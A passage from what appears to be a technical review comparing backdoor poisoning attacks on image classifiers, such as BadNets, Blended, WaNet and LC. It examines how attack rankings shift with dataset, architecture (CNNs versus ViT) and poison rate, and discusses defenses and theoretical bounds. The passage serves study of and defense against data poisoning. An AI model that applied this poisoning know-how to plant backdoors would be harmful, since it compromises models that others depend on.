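| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 97.41% | 51.24% | 47.87% | 99.22% | 83.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 98.04% | 37.02% | 34.15% | 99.73% | 61.29% |
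| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 99.33% | 49.62% | 45.29% | 99.96% | 82.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 98.93% | 99.46% | 45.50% | 95.76% | 47.19% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 79.66% | 84.67% | 49.01% | 0.02% | 0.72% |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 83.28% | 87.16% | 49.11% | 0.07% | 1.72% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 79.82% | 89.79% | 68.14% | 0.02% | 0.99% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 79.85% | 90.78% | 47.91% | 0.00% | 0.22% |

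The three convolutional networks rank the five attacks identically on each dataset. Between datasets the order changes a lot:

| Datasets compared | Tau, each convolutional network | Tau, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-100 | −0.2 | 0.53 |
| MNIST and ImageNet | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | −0.4 | 0.4 |

CIFAR-100 is a surprising exception because it lies between MNIST and ImageNet in number of classes, image size and general difficulty. MNIST consists of small gray digits in ten classes, and ImageNet of large color photographs in a thousand. None of these three properties can explain the pattern if its effect consistently rises or falls as the property increases.

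AdvDoor and Narcissus cause most of the change in order, because they work on CIFAR-100 and fail on the other two datasets. On the convolutional networks, AdvDoor beats Blended by 48 to 63 points on CIFAR-100 and loses to it by 85 to 90 points on ImageNet. These gaps repeat on three networks and are much too large to be due to chance. It is harder to say whether they reflect the attacks themselves or the way Abad and colleagues set the attacks up.

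Narcissus is at a disadvantage on ImageNet because poisoning even a whole class alters only about 0.1% of the images. That can't explain its result on MNIST, where a class is about a tenth of the dataset. AdvDoor doesn't have this limit on any dataset, because it changes labels. At the review's highest poison rate, 20%, about a quarter of a million ImageNet training images would carry its noise and the target label. An ASR of 0.02% at that rate suggests that the network couldn't detect the noise at all, or that something went wrong when the researchers prepared the trigger.

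Both attacks use faint noise tuned to influence a network, and noise strong enough for small color photographs may be too weak for other images. MNIST digit classifiers, for example, usually make mistakes only after much larger changes. If the noise was too weak, a competent attacker would strengthen it, and the reversals might shrink or disappear. Abad and colleagues report that the attacks were ineffective in these cases but don't test a stronger version.

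In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Blended was the most stable attack across datasets, including CIFAR-100, but here it averages 51.24% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. It also lowered clean accuracy from 76.87% to 66.41%, while AdvDoor lowered it by less than one point, so Blended was less well hidden. With the vision transformer, Blended reached 99.46% on CIFAR-100, so the dataset alone can't explain the poor ResNet-18 result. The trigger or the training of the convolutional networks is a more likely cause.

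The ImageNet results also show signs of uneven training. The ResNet-18 that Abad and colleagues trained without an attack had a clean accuracy of 57.72%, at least six points below every poisoned ResNet-18, and poisoning shouldn't improve a classifier that much.

The order of BadNets and WaNet is more stable. BadNets beats WaNet in all 12 rows, though by less than a point in two rows on MNIST, where both attacks almost always succeed.

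The dataset also affects how attacks rank after a defense is applied. On MNIST, Abad and colleagues found that two of the better defenses, NAD and PDB, left BadNets, Blended and WaNet with similar ASRs of about 10% to 18%. (NAD retrains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, and PDB plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's.) On CIFAR-100, the same defenses cut the ASRs of simple patch and overlay attacks to 1% or less, but Narcissus often remained effective. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which is designed to pick out a clean subset of the training data, removed the backdoors while keeping the model useful. It left BadNets, Blended and WaNet with ASRs below 1%, too close to zero to rank.

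## Whether the order changes with the architecture

The best-supported reversal in BackdoorBench comes from changing only the network. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% poison rate, LC beat BadNets by 16 points on PreAct-ResNet18 and lost to it by 71 points on VGG-19. In Abad and colleagues' tests, however, the five attacks came in the same order on ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, all of them convolutional, whichever dataset they used.

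These results are compatible. Abad and colleagues didn't test LC, and they averaged each attack's scores over several poison rates. LC does badly on VGG-19 at 1% and 5% but well at 10%, so an average would have hidden part of its weakness even if they had tested it. Whether the network affects the ranking may depend on which attacks and poison rates a benchmark includes.

### ResNet, DenseNet and VGG in TrojanZoo

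Pang and colleagues compared attacks on three convolutional networks. The attacks generally worked best on ResNet, less well on DenseNet and worst on VGG, but Latent Backdoor, IMC and ESB had about the same ASR on all three.

They attribute the steady ASR of Latent Backdoor and IMC to the way these attacks are optimized. A ceiling effect may also contribute. Both attacks reach 100% ASR on ResNet18 even with a faint trigger, so they could become weaker on VGG without a visible change in ASR. ESB's result is expected, because its added module works the same way beside any network.

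Differences like these change the gaps between attacks more than their order. IMC and Latent Backdoor already lead on ResNet18, so their lead grows on a network where TrojanNN and BadNets do worse. Pang and colleagues don't report any reversal of the order.

The order of the three networks also matches their accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, which is 95.37% for ResNet18, 93.84% for DenseNet121 and 92.44% for VGG13. Two unrelated orders of three networks would match one time in six, so this could be a coincidence. But a network that is better at learning to classify photographs may also be better at learning triggers, whatever its internal structure.

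### How a shortcut could carry the trigger

Pang and colleagues prefer a structural explanation. They suggest that the connections that skip layers in ResNet and DenseNet, which help useful features travel through the network, also help the trigger's signal travel. Wu and colleagues later proposed the same idea for residual connections, the kind ResNet uses.

Write $h_l$ for the signal that enters layer $l$ and $F_l$ for what the layer computes. A plain network such as VGG passes on only $F_l(h_l)$, while a residual network passes on $h_l + F_l(h_l)$. Now let $h'_l$ be the signal for the same image with the trigger, and $\Delta_l = h'_l - h_l$ the difference that the trigger makes. Then

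$$\text{plain:}\quad \Delta_{l+1} = F_l(h'_l) - F_l(h_l)$$

$$\text{residual:}\quad \Delta_{l+1} = \Delta_l + F_l(h'_l) - F_l(h_l)$$

If one layer of a plain network gives the same output with and without the trigger, later layers cannot detect the trigger. In a residual network, the skip connection preserves the trigger's signal $\Delta_l$, so a later layer can still use it. DenseNet's connections have a similar effect.

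A residual network might keep a trigger more easily, but a plain network can learn to keep one too. The trigger predicts the label of every dirty-label poisoned image, so training pushes each layer to pass it on. BadNets reached 95.93% at a 10% poison rate on VGG-19, which has no residual connections.

While training IMC, Pang and colleagues also halved the gradients (the values used to update each weight) that flow back through the skip connections. At a trigger transparency of 0.9, this raised IMC's ASR slightly, with the largest gain for a 2×2 trigger. An attacker can therefore gain a little by exploiting the network's structure. However, the experiment changed only how the network learned, not how signals travel forward through it, so it doesn't test whether skip connections carry the trigger.

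### VGG is not always the hardest network to attack

For the 2024 version of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues compared five attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, ConvNeXt-tiny and VGG-19 with batch normalization (VGG19-BN). Blended had a similar ASR on all three. BadNets did especially well on VGG19-BN. SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack, whose changes vary from image to image, were generally weaker on VGG19-BN than on the other two networks, which both have residual connections.

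This is stronger evidence of an interaction than TrojanZoo's, because the same network helps one attack and hinders others. In BackdoorBench's 2022 results on CIFAR-10, BadNets also did better on VGG-19 than on PreAct-ResNet18, by about nine points at a 1% poison rate and six at 5%. TrojanZoo's order, with VGG the least vulnerable, therefore doesn't hold for BadNets in BackdoorBench. This might be because TrojanZoo's attacker retrains a clean network, while BackdoorBench's convolutional networks in 2022 learned the trigger and the ordinary classes together from scratch.

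The training recipe could also explain part of the result for the varying triggers. WaNet and BppAttack have their own learning-rate schedule, which may work poorly with VGG19-BN. SSBA uses the same schedule as BadNets and Blended, so a difference in schedule can't explain its weakness.

Abad and colleagues' scores for WaNet give the residual explanation little support. With CIFAR-100, WaNet did worse on VGG-19 than on ResNet-18, as the explanation predicts. But it did equally well on both networks with ImageNet, and 43 points better on VGG-19 with MNIST.

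### The backdoor activation ratio

To look for the trigger's signal inside a network, Wu and colleagues defined the backdoor activation ratio (BAR). They calculate it for one layer at a time:

1. Run a set of images through the trained network, half of them clean and half with the trigger.
2. For each unit in the layer, record how strongly it responds to every image, and pick the $k$ images with the strongest responses.
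3. Calculate the share of those $k$ images that have the trigger.
4. Take the highest share among all units in the layer.

As a formula, with $T_k(j)$ for the top $k$ images of unit $j$ and $P$ for the set of triggered images,

$$\text{BAR}_l = \max_{j \in \text{layer } l} \frac{|T_k(j) \cap P|}{k}$$

If nine of a unit's ten strongest responses are to triggered images, and no other unit in the layer has more, the layer's BAR is 0.9. Calculating BAR for every layer gives a curve from the first layer to the last.

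Wu and colleagues drew these curves for models with a 1% poison rate. For each attack, the networks with more area under the curve also had a higher ASR. The curves for PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny were fairly stable across datasets and attacks. Those for VGG19-BN varied much more and sometimes stayed very low even in the last layers. Based on this, they suggest that residual connections may amplify the backdoor's signal, though they call their analysis preliminary.

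The match between BAR and ASR adds little information in the later layers, because a backdoor can only work if some units respond to the trigger. A network with a high ASR should therefore have a high BAR there whatever its architecture, and a low BAR in the last layers of VGG19-BN mostly confirms that the attack failed. The early and middle layers are more useful because they could show where the network stops responding to the trigger, but even there BAR measures only an association and doesn't show that the units it identifies cause the wrong prediction.

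BAR also depends on $k$ and on the number of units in the layer. Suppose $k$ is 10 and none of a layer's 512 units responds to the trigger, so chance alone decides which images reach each unit's top ten. Each unit then has about a 1.1% chance of having nine or more triggered images in its top ten. If the units are independent, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them does, which gives the layer a BAR of at least 0.9 with no backdoor. This is much less likely with a larger $k$, and the very low curves on VGG19-BN suggest that Wu and colleagues used a larger $k$. Still, comparing each layer's BAR with the same layer's BAR in a clean network would be safer.

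Even a perfect measure of the signal couldn't show that residual connections are responsible, because ConvNeXt-tiny and VGG19-BN also differ in their filters, their normalization and how they downsample the image. A direct test would be to train the same ResNet with and without residual connections, bring both versions to the same clean accuracy and compare several attacks on them. Neither benchmark suite reports such a test.

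### Why attacks failed on EfficientNet-B3

The largest failures in BackdoorBench were on EfficientNet-B3, which has residual connections. At a 5% poison rate on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that BadNets, LC, SSBA and WaNet all failed to plant a backdoor in it, while PreAct-ResNet18 was easy to backdoor under the same training scheme. They conclude that an attack can perform completely differently on different architectures.

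But EfficientNet-B3 hadn't learned the ordinary task well either. The table compares each network's clean accuracy without poison with the highest ASR that any of the eight attacks reached on it:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Highest ASR, 0.5% poison rate | Highest ASR, 1% | Highest ASR, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.90% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 99.6% |
| VGG-19 | 91.38% | 75.3% | 89.5% | 98.0% |
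| DenseNet-161 | 86.82% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 96.6% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 84.44% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 64.69% | 22.3% | 24.9% | 99.1% |

At the two lower poison rates, EfficientNet-B3 is far below the other networks in both clean accuracy and highest ASR, which is consistent with poor training causing the failures. Among the other four networks, clean accuracy predicts the highest ASR poorly. For example, MobileNetV3-Large has lower clean accuracy than DenseNet-161 but a higher ASR at poison rates of 1% and 5%.

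Poor training can't be the whole explanation, because SIG reached 99.1% on EfficientNet-B3 at a 5% poison rate. SIG's waves cover the whole image, while the four triggers that failed are either small or very subtle. A network that loses fine detail would do poorly on those triggers and on small photographs too.

EfficientNet-B3's design makes this plausible. It normally takes photographs about 300 pixels wide, and its first layer halves their width and height, which does more harm to a 32×32 image with a 3×3 patch. But DenseNet-161 and MobileNetV3-Large also shrink the image at the start, and they learned CIFAR-10 much better. Wu and colleagues trained every network from scratch without extra techniques, and they say this explains the low accuracy of some models.

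GTSRB would be a better dataset than CIFAR-10 for testing whether the attacks fail because of the architecture or because of poor training. EfficientNet-B3 reaches 87.39% accuracy on GTSRB, against 98.46% for PreAct-ResNet18, a much smaller gap than on CIFAR-10. If the same four attacks also failed on GTSRB, the architecture would be a more likely cause. Wu and colleagues discuss the failures only on CIFAR-10, where they are weak evidence that EfficientNet-B3's architecture resists these attacks.

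### How a vision transformer processes a trigger

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 tiles of 16×16 pixels, arranged in 14 rows of 14. It turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token, adds information about the tile's position, and includes one extra token that it uses to choose the class.

In each layer, every token collects information from all the others. For token $i$, the network calculates a weight for each token $j$ and adds up their contributions:

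$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The network computes the lists $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. The weights $a_{ij}$ for one token add up to 1. This step is called self-attention, and it can move information across the image in one layer. A convolutional layer combines only neighboring pixels, so information from a corner may need many layers to reach the center.

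The formula shows why small and large triggers might behave differently. Suppose a patch changes the contribution of a single tile by $\Delta$. The class token's output changes by only $\Delta/196$ if it gives all 196 tiles the same weight, but by close to $\Delta$ if the network learns to give that tile nearly all the weight. A faint trigger over the whole image changes every tile a little, and those changes can add up even when the weights are equal. Self-attention can therefore help a small trigger more, but only if the network learns to focus on the patched tile.

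Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, found that transformers are more sensitive than convolutional networks to patch-wise triggers, which are exactly the size of one tile, and attribute this to self-attention. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, report that Yuan and colleagues also found these triggers more effective than blended ones against transformers. If that applied to small triggers in general, BadNets should overtake Blended on a transformer.

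### BadNets and Blended on ViT-B/16

It didn't in BackdoorBench. Wu and colleagues tested six attacks on ViT-B/16 with CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate:

| Attack | ASR, PreAct-ResNet18 | ASR, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 99.92% | 99.72% |
| LC | 99.92% | 99.84% |
| SIG | 98.27% | 92.60% |
| Input-aware | 98.26% | 96.28% |
| SSBA | 97.86% | 97.58% |
| BadNets | 95.03% | 94.11% |

Blended leads BadNets by about five points on both networks. Kendall's tau between the two columns is 0.41, but SIG is in three of the four pairs that change order, and tau is 0.74 without it. SIG's fall from third to last could easily be chance or a side effect of the difference in training. All the attacks work so well at this poison rate that their order is weak evidence of how transformers differ.

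The comparison isn't controlled either, because the network, the starting weights and the image size all changed together, and any of them could hide or produce a difference. Wu and colleagues started ViT-B/16 from weights trained on ImageNet but trained PreAct-ResNet18 from scratch. They also enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels for the transformer, which would otherwise have divided each image into only four tiles. For the data-poisoning attacks, they added the trigger before enlarging the images.

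Enlarging the image also enlarged the 3×3 BadNets patch to about 21×21 pixels, so it filled the corner tile and extended into three others. Yuan and colleagues' claim is about triggers that fit one tile exactly, which BackdoorBench doesn't test.

The 2024 version probably uses the same kind of model and so has the same problem. It lists the same clean accuracy for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, 96.56%. On Tiny ImageNet, its ViT-B/16 reaches 76.98%, 19 points above PreAct-ResNet18. That accuracy would be hard to achieve by training a transformer from scratch on 100,000 images.

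Abad and colleagues' results show a much larger change. On CIFAR-100, Blended ranked fourth on the three convolutional networks but first on ViT-B/16, where its ASR was at least 48 points higher. Tau between the transformer's order and the convolutional networks' order is only 0.2 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.95 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. On those last two datasets, Blended's ASR was at most about six points higher on the transformer. Blended had room to improve on ImageNet, so it should have gained more there if transformers were simply better at learning whole-image triggers.

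### A comparison with the same starting point

The best-controlled comparison is by Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*. They started all five networks from weights trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then trained each on poisoned data. Two are transformers, ViT and its variant DeiT. Another, BiT (Big Transfer), is a large convolutional network based on ResNet. The attacker altered less than 10% of the training images and did not control the training.

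| Network | CIFAR-10, BadNets / WaNet | GTSRB, BadNets / WaNet | Tiny ImageNet, BadNets / WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 98.47% / 99.98% | 96.46% / 99.74% | 98.02% / 99.99% |
| DeiT | 97.82% / 99.99% | 95.62% / 98.27% | 95.77% / 98.53% |
| BiT | 97.09% / 99.99% | 94.77% / 99.98% | 96.94% / 99.99% |
| ResNet18 | 97.17% / 99.92% | 94.33% / 99.74% | 96.16% / 99.98% |
| VGG11 | 96.95% / 99.71% | 91.21% / 99.48% | 88.57% / 99.21% |

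BadNets did best on ViT on all three datasets, which fits the idea that transformers are more sensitive to small patches. But ViT's lead over the best convolutional network was only one to two points, and DeiT was behind both ResNet18 and BiT on Tiny ImageNet. BadNets did worst on VGG11 on all three datasets, which matches the TrojanZoo results and differs from those in BackdoorBench, although VGG11 also had the lowest clean accuracy each time.

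In one study, WaNet beats BadNets in all 15 comparisons, by between 1.5 and 10.6 points. In Abad and colleagues' results, BadNets beats WaNet in all 12 comparisons, which also cover ResNet, VGG and a vision transformer. Changing the network did not change the order in either study, but some other difference between the studies reversed it. WaNet's warp settings are a good candidate, because Wu and colleagues found that its ASR depends heavily on them.

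Part of WaNet's lead also came with lower clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, ViT's clean accuracy was 86.46% with BadNets and 77.48% with WaNet. That WaNet result might not count under TrojanZoo's three-point limit on lost accuracy.

### Removing or blocking the trigger

The architecture seems to matter more once a defense is applied. At a 5% poison rate on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked well on MobileNetV3-Large, and that Neural Cleanse and ANP removed most backdoors from DenseNet-161. But most defenses failed on PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19.

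ABL, which looks for images the network learns unusually fast, gave almost opposite results on the residual network and the transformer. On PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poison rate, only Input-aware still worked against it. On ViT-B/16, Wu and colleagues found that Blended, LC and SSBA kept ASRs above 98%, Input-aware 93.21% and SIG 86.47%. Only BadNets' ASR fell to zero, but that model's clean accuracy also fell to 10%, so ABL had made the classifier useless. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet may learn clean photographs so quickly that the poisoned ones no longer stand out.

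Fine-tuning reduced the success rates of all six attacks on ViT-B/16 to between 0.78% and 25.14%, but for the five data-poisoning attacks it also cut clean accuracy to between 33% and 45%. A few more epochs on clean images shouldn't lower accuracy that much. Wu and colleagues kept the settings they used for convolutional networks, and a learning rate too high for the transformer could explain the drop. These results therefore don't show which attacks would survive a well-tuned defense.

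Small and whole-image triggers also have different weaknesses on a transformer. Doan and colleagues divided test images into squares and either removed some at random or shuffled them. Removing even a few squares greatly reduced BadNets' ASR on ViT, while ViT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB fell only slightly with almost half the image missing. On the convolutional networks, ASR fell less and clean accuracy fell more. Random removal is equally likely to hit the trigger on every network, so the difference must come from how each network responds to missing squares.

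Shuffling had the opposite effect on whole-image triggers, greatly reducing ViT's clean accuracy but hardly affecting the ASR of attacks such as Reflection. Doan and colleagues detect triggered images by applying both operations and checking how often the model's prediction changes. If a defender only removed squares, whole-image triggers would probably look stronger than BadNets on a transformer, even if the two were equally successful before.

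Blocking part of the image could have a similar effect. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) found that methods for explaining a network's decisions highlight the trigger on transformers but not on convolutional networks. Their defence uses these methods to find and cover the trigger at test time, which greatly reduces the ASR. Covering one region works against a patch but would leave most of a Blended or SIG trigger in place.

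### Moving the trigger at test time

An attacker may not be able to put the trigger exactly where it was in the training images. Liu and colleagues trained networks with a trigger in one place and then moved it. On a small convolutional network, the ASR depended strongly on the trigger's position. On a vision transformer, the trigger also worked in neighboring tiles, and stronger triggers worked over a wider area.

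The two tests differ in more than the network. The convolutional network had three convolutional layers and was trained on CIFAR-10, while the transformer started from pretrained weights and used ImageNet. The triggers were similar in strength, though. The fainter 3×3 trigger and the fainter 16×16 trigger both changed color values by about 4% of the full brightness range (root mean square).

The dataset may also affect how sensitive a network is to the trigger's position. Wu and colleagues moved the BadNets patch between corners on PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right, but not in the bottom corners. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100. Random left-right flips of the CIFAR-10 training images would produce the same pattern, so sensitivity to position may depend on the training as well as on the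 network.

Liu and colleagues used their finding to build PASTA, an attack on vision transformers that varies the trigger's position from one poisoned training image to the next. It also tunes the trigger and the network together, as IMC does. PASTA's ASR averaged 99.13% over all tile positions on four datasets. This flexibility would not help PASTA in a benchmark that tests each trigger only where it appeared during training.

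## Whether the order changes with the poison rate

On VGG-19, BadNets led LC by 71 points at a 1% poison rate and by 51 points at 5%, but LC led by 1.5 points at 10%. The dataset, network and training were the same at all three rates, so the poison rate alone changed the order.

The ranking of attacks can change with the poison rate. Without a defense, more poison nearly always raises ASR, and attacks change places because ASR rises sooner or faster for some than for others. When the victim applies a defense, more poison sometimes lowers ASR, and the ranking can change far more.

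### Success rates without a defense

Wu and colleagues report these undefended results for CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18. The number in parentheses is the attack's rank at that poison rate.

| Attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 56.11% (1) | 93.30% (1) | 94.88% (1) | 99.61% (1) | 99.92% (1) |
| SIG | 41.27% (3) | 82.43% (2) | 83.40% (4) | 97.09% (4) | 98.27% (4) |
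| LF | 12.72% (4) | 75.09% (3) | 86.46% (3) | 98.03% (3) | 99.28% (3) |
| Input-aware | 47.32% (2) | 56.06% (4) | 79.18% (5) | 90.20% (6) | 98.26% (5) |
| LC | 4.67% (5) | 18.61% (7) | 90.63% (2) | 99.50% (2) | 99.92% (1) |
| SSBA | 1.62% (6) | 35.67% (6) | 73.44% (7) | 94.91% (5) | 97.86% (6) |
| BadNets | 1.23% (7) | 50.06% (5) | 74.73% (6) | 88.74% (7) | 95.03% (7) |
| WaNet | 0.78% (8) | 1.12% (8) | 12.63% (8) | 85.50% (8) | 89.73% (8) |

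No attack beats Blended at any rate, and WaNet is always last. Of the 28 pairs of attacks, 10 change order at least once. In seven of those, each attack leads by more than five points at some rate:

| Pair | Lead at a lower rate | Lead at a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input-aware and LF | Input-aware by 34.6 points at 0.1% | LF by 19.0 at 0.5% |
| Input-aware and SIG | Input-aware by 6.1 at 0.1% | SIG by 26.4 at 0.5% |
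| Input-aware and LC | Input-aware by 37.5 at 0.5% | LC by 11.5 at 1% |
| SSBA and LC | SSBA by 17.1 at 0.5% | LC by 17.2 at 1% |
| BadNets and LC | BadNets by 31.5 at 0.5% | LC by 15.9 at 1% |
| SIG and LC | SIG by 63.8 at 0.5% | LC by 7.2 at 1% |
| BadNets and SSBA | BadNets by 14.4 at 0.5% | SSBA by 6.2 at 5% |

The clearest reversal is between Input-aware and LF. It would hold as long as scores vary by less than about 6.7 points between trained networks, and the five-seed runs on this network suggest that they vary by less than that.

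The attack ranking changes mostly at poison rates below 1%. Kendall's tau between the ranking at 10% and the ranking at a lower rate is 0.55 at 0.1%, 0.47 at 0.5%, and 0.91 at both 1% and 5%. LC causes much of the disagreement at 0.5%, and removing it raises tau there to 0.81.

On some networks, the order still changes substantially when the poison rate rises above 1%. Tau between the 1% and 10% rankings is 0.93 on DenseNet-161, but 0.64 on VGG-19 and 0.36 on MobileNetV3-Large.

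ASR rises with every increase in poison rate for all six data-poisoning attacks on the four networks other than the badly trained EfficientNet-B3. With four increases in rate, that makes 96 comparisons. The only falls of more than two points are for Input-aware, whose attacker trains a trigger generator along with the network. On VGG-19, for example, its ASR dropped from 75.27% to 58.09% when the poison rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%. Its training probably varies more between runs.

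### Where each attack starts to work

Many of these curves stay near zero and then climb steeply. On VGG-19, BadNets went from 3.71% with 250 poisoned images to 83.98% with 500. A useful summary is therefore the lowest tested poison rate at which an attack's ASR passes 50%, which this table gives for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3-Large | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
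| Blended | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| SIG | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| LF | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| SSBA | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| LC | 1% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| WaNet | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The order of these thresholds is fairly similar on all four networks. Blended and SIG, whose fixed triggers cover the whole image, have low thresholds on every network, and WaNet has the highest or ties for it. The networks differ mostly in how high the thresholds are, and attacks need the least poison on PreAct-ResNet18.

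This explains the size of the reversal between LC and BadNets when the network changes. On VGG-19, a 1% poison rate is above the threshold for BadNets but far below the one for LC, whereas on PreAct-ResNet18 it is above both. The gap between the attacks at a single rate can be very large even if their thresholds move only a few steps.

Averages over poison rates are also hard to interpret. In Abad and colleagues' results, WaNet's average ASR was between 45% and 50% in many settings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. An average in that range could come from an attack that succeeds at half the poison rates and fails at the rest, or from one that succeeds about half the time at every rate.

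Part of the threshold probably comes from how the network learns poisoned images. Wu and colleagues counted forgetting events, in which the network classifies a training image correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next. The network often forgot poisoned images more than clean ones at poison rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, but usually forgot them less at 5% and 10%. With few poisoned images, the network may be memorizing each one separately instead of learning the trigger they share.

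### Why thresholds and slopes differ

The formula behind DSA, for the probability that an ideal classifier gives to the target class, offers a simple way to think about these curves. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is how many times as common an image like $x$ is among triggered images as among clean ones, and $\rho$ is the poison rate. If no clean image like $x$ belongs to the target class, the classifier gives that class a probability above one half when

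$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

The ideal classifier's ASR is at least the share of triggered images that meet this condition. More poison lowers the required ratio, so that share can never fall. Two invented attacks show how the curves can still cross:

| Invented numbers | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio must exceed | 999 | 199 | 99 | 19 | 9 |
| Attack A: every image has a ratio of 150 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
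| Attack B: half the images have 2,000, half have 15 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The typical ratio determines the threshold, and how much the ratio varies between images determines the slope. BadNets on VGG-19 looks a little like attack A. Input-aware on PreAct-ResNet18 looks a little like attack B, since it gains only nine points as the poison rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Nobody has measured these ratios for real attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

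A real network learns from a limited number of images and makes mistakes. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, a different team from the one behind DSA, prove limits on how large those mistakes can be. They consider two classes and a trigger that shifts every image by the same amount $\eta$. Let $R_{\text{mix}}$ be the model's average error on data with the same mixture of clean and triggered images as the training set, and $R_{\text{trig}}$ its error on triggered images alone. If the trigger is large enough, then

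$$R_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{\rho} + C\left(\frac{h(\eta)}{\rho}\right)^{a}$$

Here $C$ and $a$ depend on the error measure, and $a$ is between 0 and 1. The term $h(\eta)$ measures how far clean images spread out in the trigger's direction. It is the share of a class's clean images that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the class average in that direction, for whichever class has the larger share.

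The first term is easy to explain. Suppose a model is wrong on 0.1% of the mixture. At a 10% poison rate, it can be wrong on at most 1% of the triggered images. At a 0.1% poison rate, it could be wrong on all of them with the same overall error, so a low overall error no longer guarantees a working backdoor.

Attacks differ in the second term. It shrinks if the trigger moves images a long way, or moves them in a direction in which clean images hardly vary, so such a trigger can work with a smaller $\rho$. Wang and colleagues prove that the best direction is the one with the least variation if clean images follow a bell-shaped distribution in every direction. If clean images don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction works, given enough data and a fixed poison rate.

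These bounds on error don't predict ASR for a particular network. A matching lower bound also rises as $\rho$ falls, but its constants depend on the data, so it doesn't determine whether BadNets needs a poison rate of 0.5% or 5%.

The paper's experiments vary the trigger more than the poison rate. In one, the researchers trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch at a 5% poison rate. As they raised the patch's brightness value from 1 to 30, accuracy on triggered images rose from 51% to 99%. They treat brightness as the size of the trigger, but they also say the patch replaces the original pixels. If so, a nearly black patch with a value of 1 should usually change a photograph more than one with a value of 30. Brightness is a better measure of size on MNIST, where the background is black, and accuracy there rose from 72% to 99%.

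Another experiment found that, relative to natural variation, WaNet changes images more than BadNets does in directions where images vary little. Wang and colleagues take this as confirming that WaNet is more effective, but in BackdoorBench's results WaNet needs more poison than BadNets on all four networks in the table. This may be because WaNet's attacker also trains the network to ignore other warps, so that only the chosen one activates the backdoor. That is a harder task than the theory assumes. Weak warp settings could also be the cause.

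### The number or the share of poisoned images

The theorems use the share of poisoned images, but the tests on ImageNet suggested that the number matters more. We can estimate the difference by assuming that ASR on CIFAR-10 rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of poisoned images between the tested rates. BadNets would then need about 570 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 to match its ASR from about 1,300 (0.1%) on ImageNet, and Blended would need about 1,800 to match its own.

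The number of poisoned images is off by a factor of 2.3 for BadNets and 1.4 for Blended, in opposite directions. The share is off by a factor of about 11 for BadNets and 35 for Blended. Chen and colleagues also got an ASR above 90% from about 50 poisoned images among 600,000, which is hard to explain if the share determines whether the attack works.

The theory allows for this because a model's error usually falls as the training set grows. If $R_{\text{mix}}$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training images, the first term of the bound stays constant when the number of poisoned images grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Going from 50,000 images to 1.3 million, a 26-fold increase, would then take only about five times as many poisoned images. The bound gives only a sufficient number, so fewer may be enough, and image classifiers may not improve that quickly.

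Wang and colleagues leave open what happens as the poisoned share of the training data shrinks toward zero. They conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning method, giving nearest-neighbor classifiers as an example. If a classifier takes a vote among the five most similar training images, the attacker needs only three poisoned images near each triggered test image. Adding clean images to the training set doesn't change the result as long as none are near the triggered images. But the attacker needs more poisoned images if the number of votes grows with the dataset.

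A direct test would keep the same 500 poisoned images and add more and more clean ones from the same source. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also changed the photographs, the number of classes and the image size.

### Rankings at very low rates

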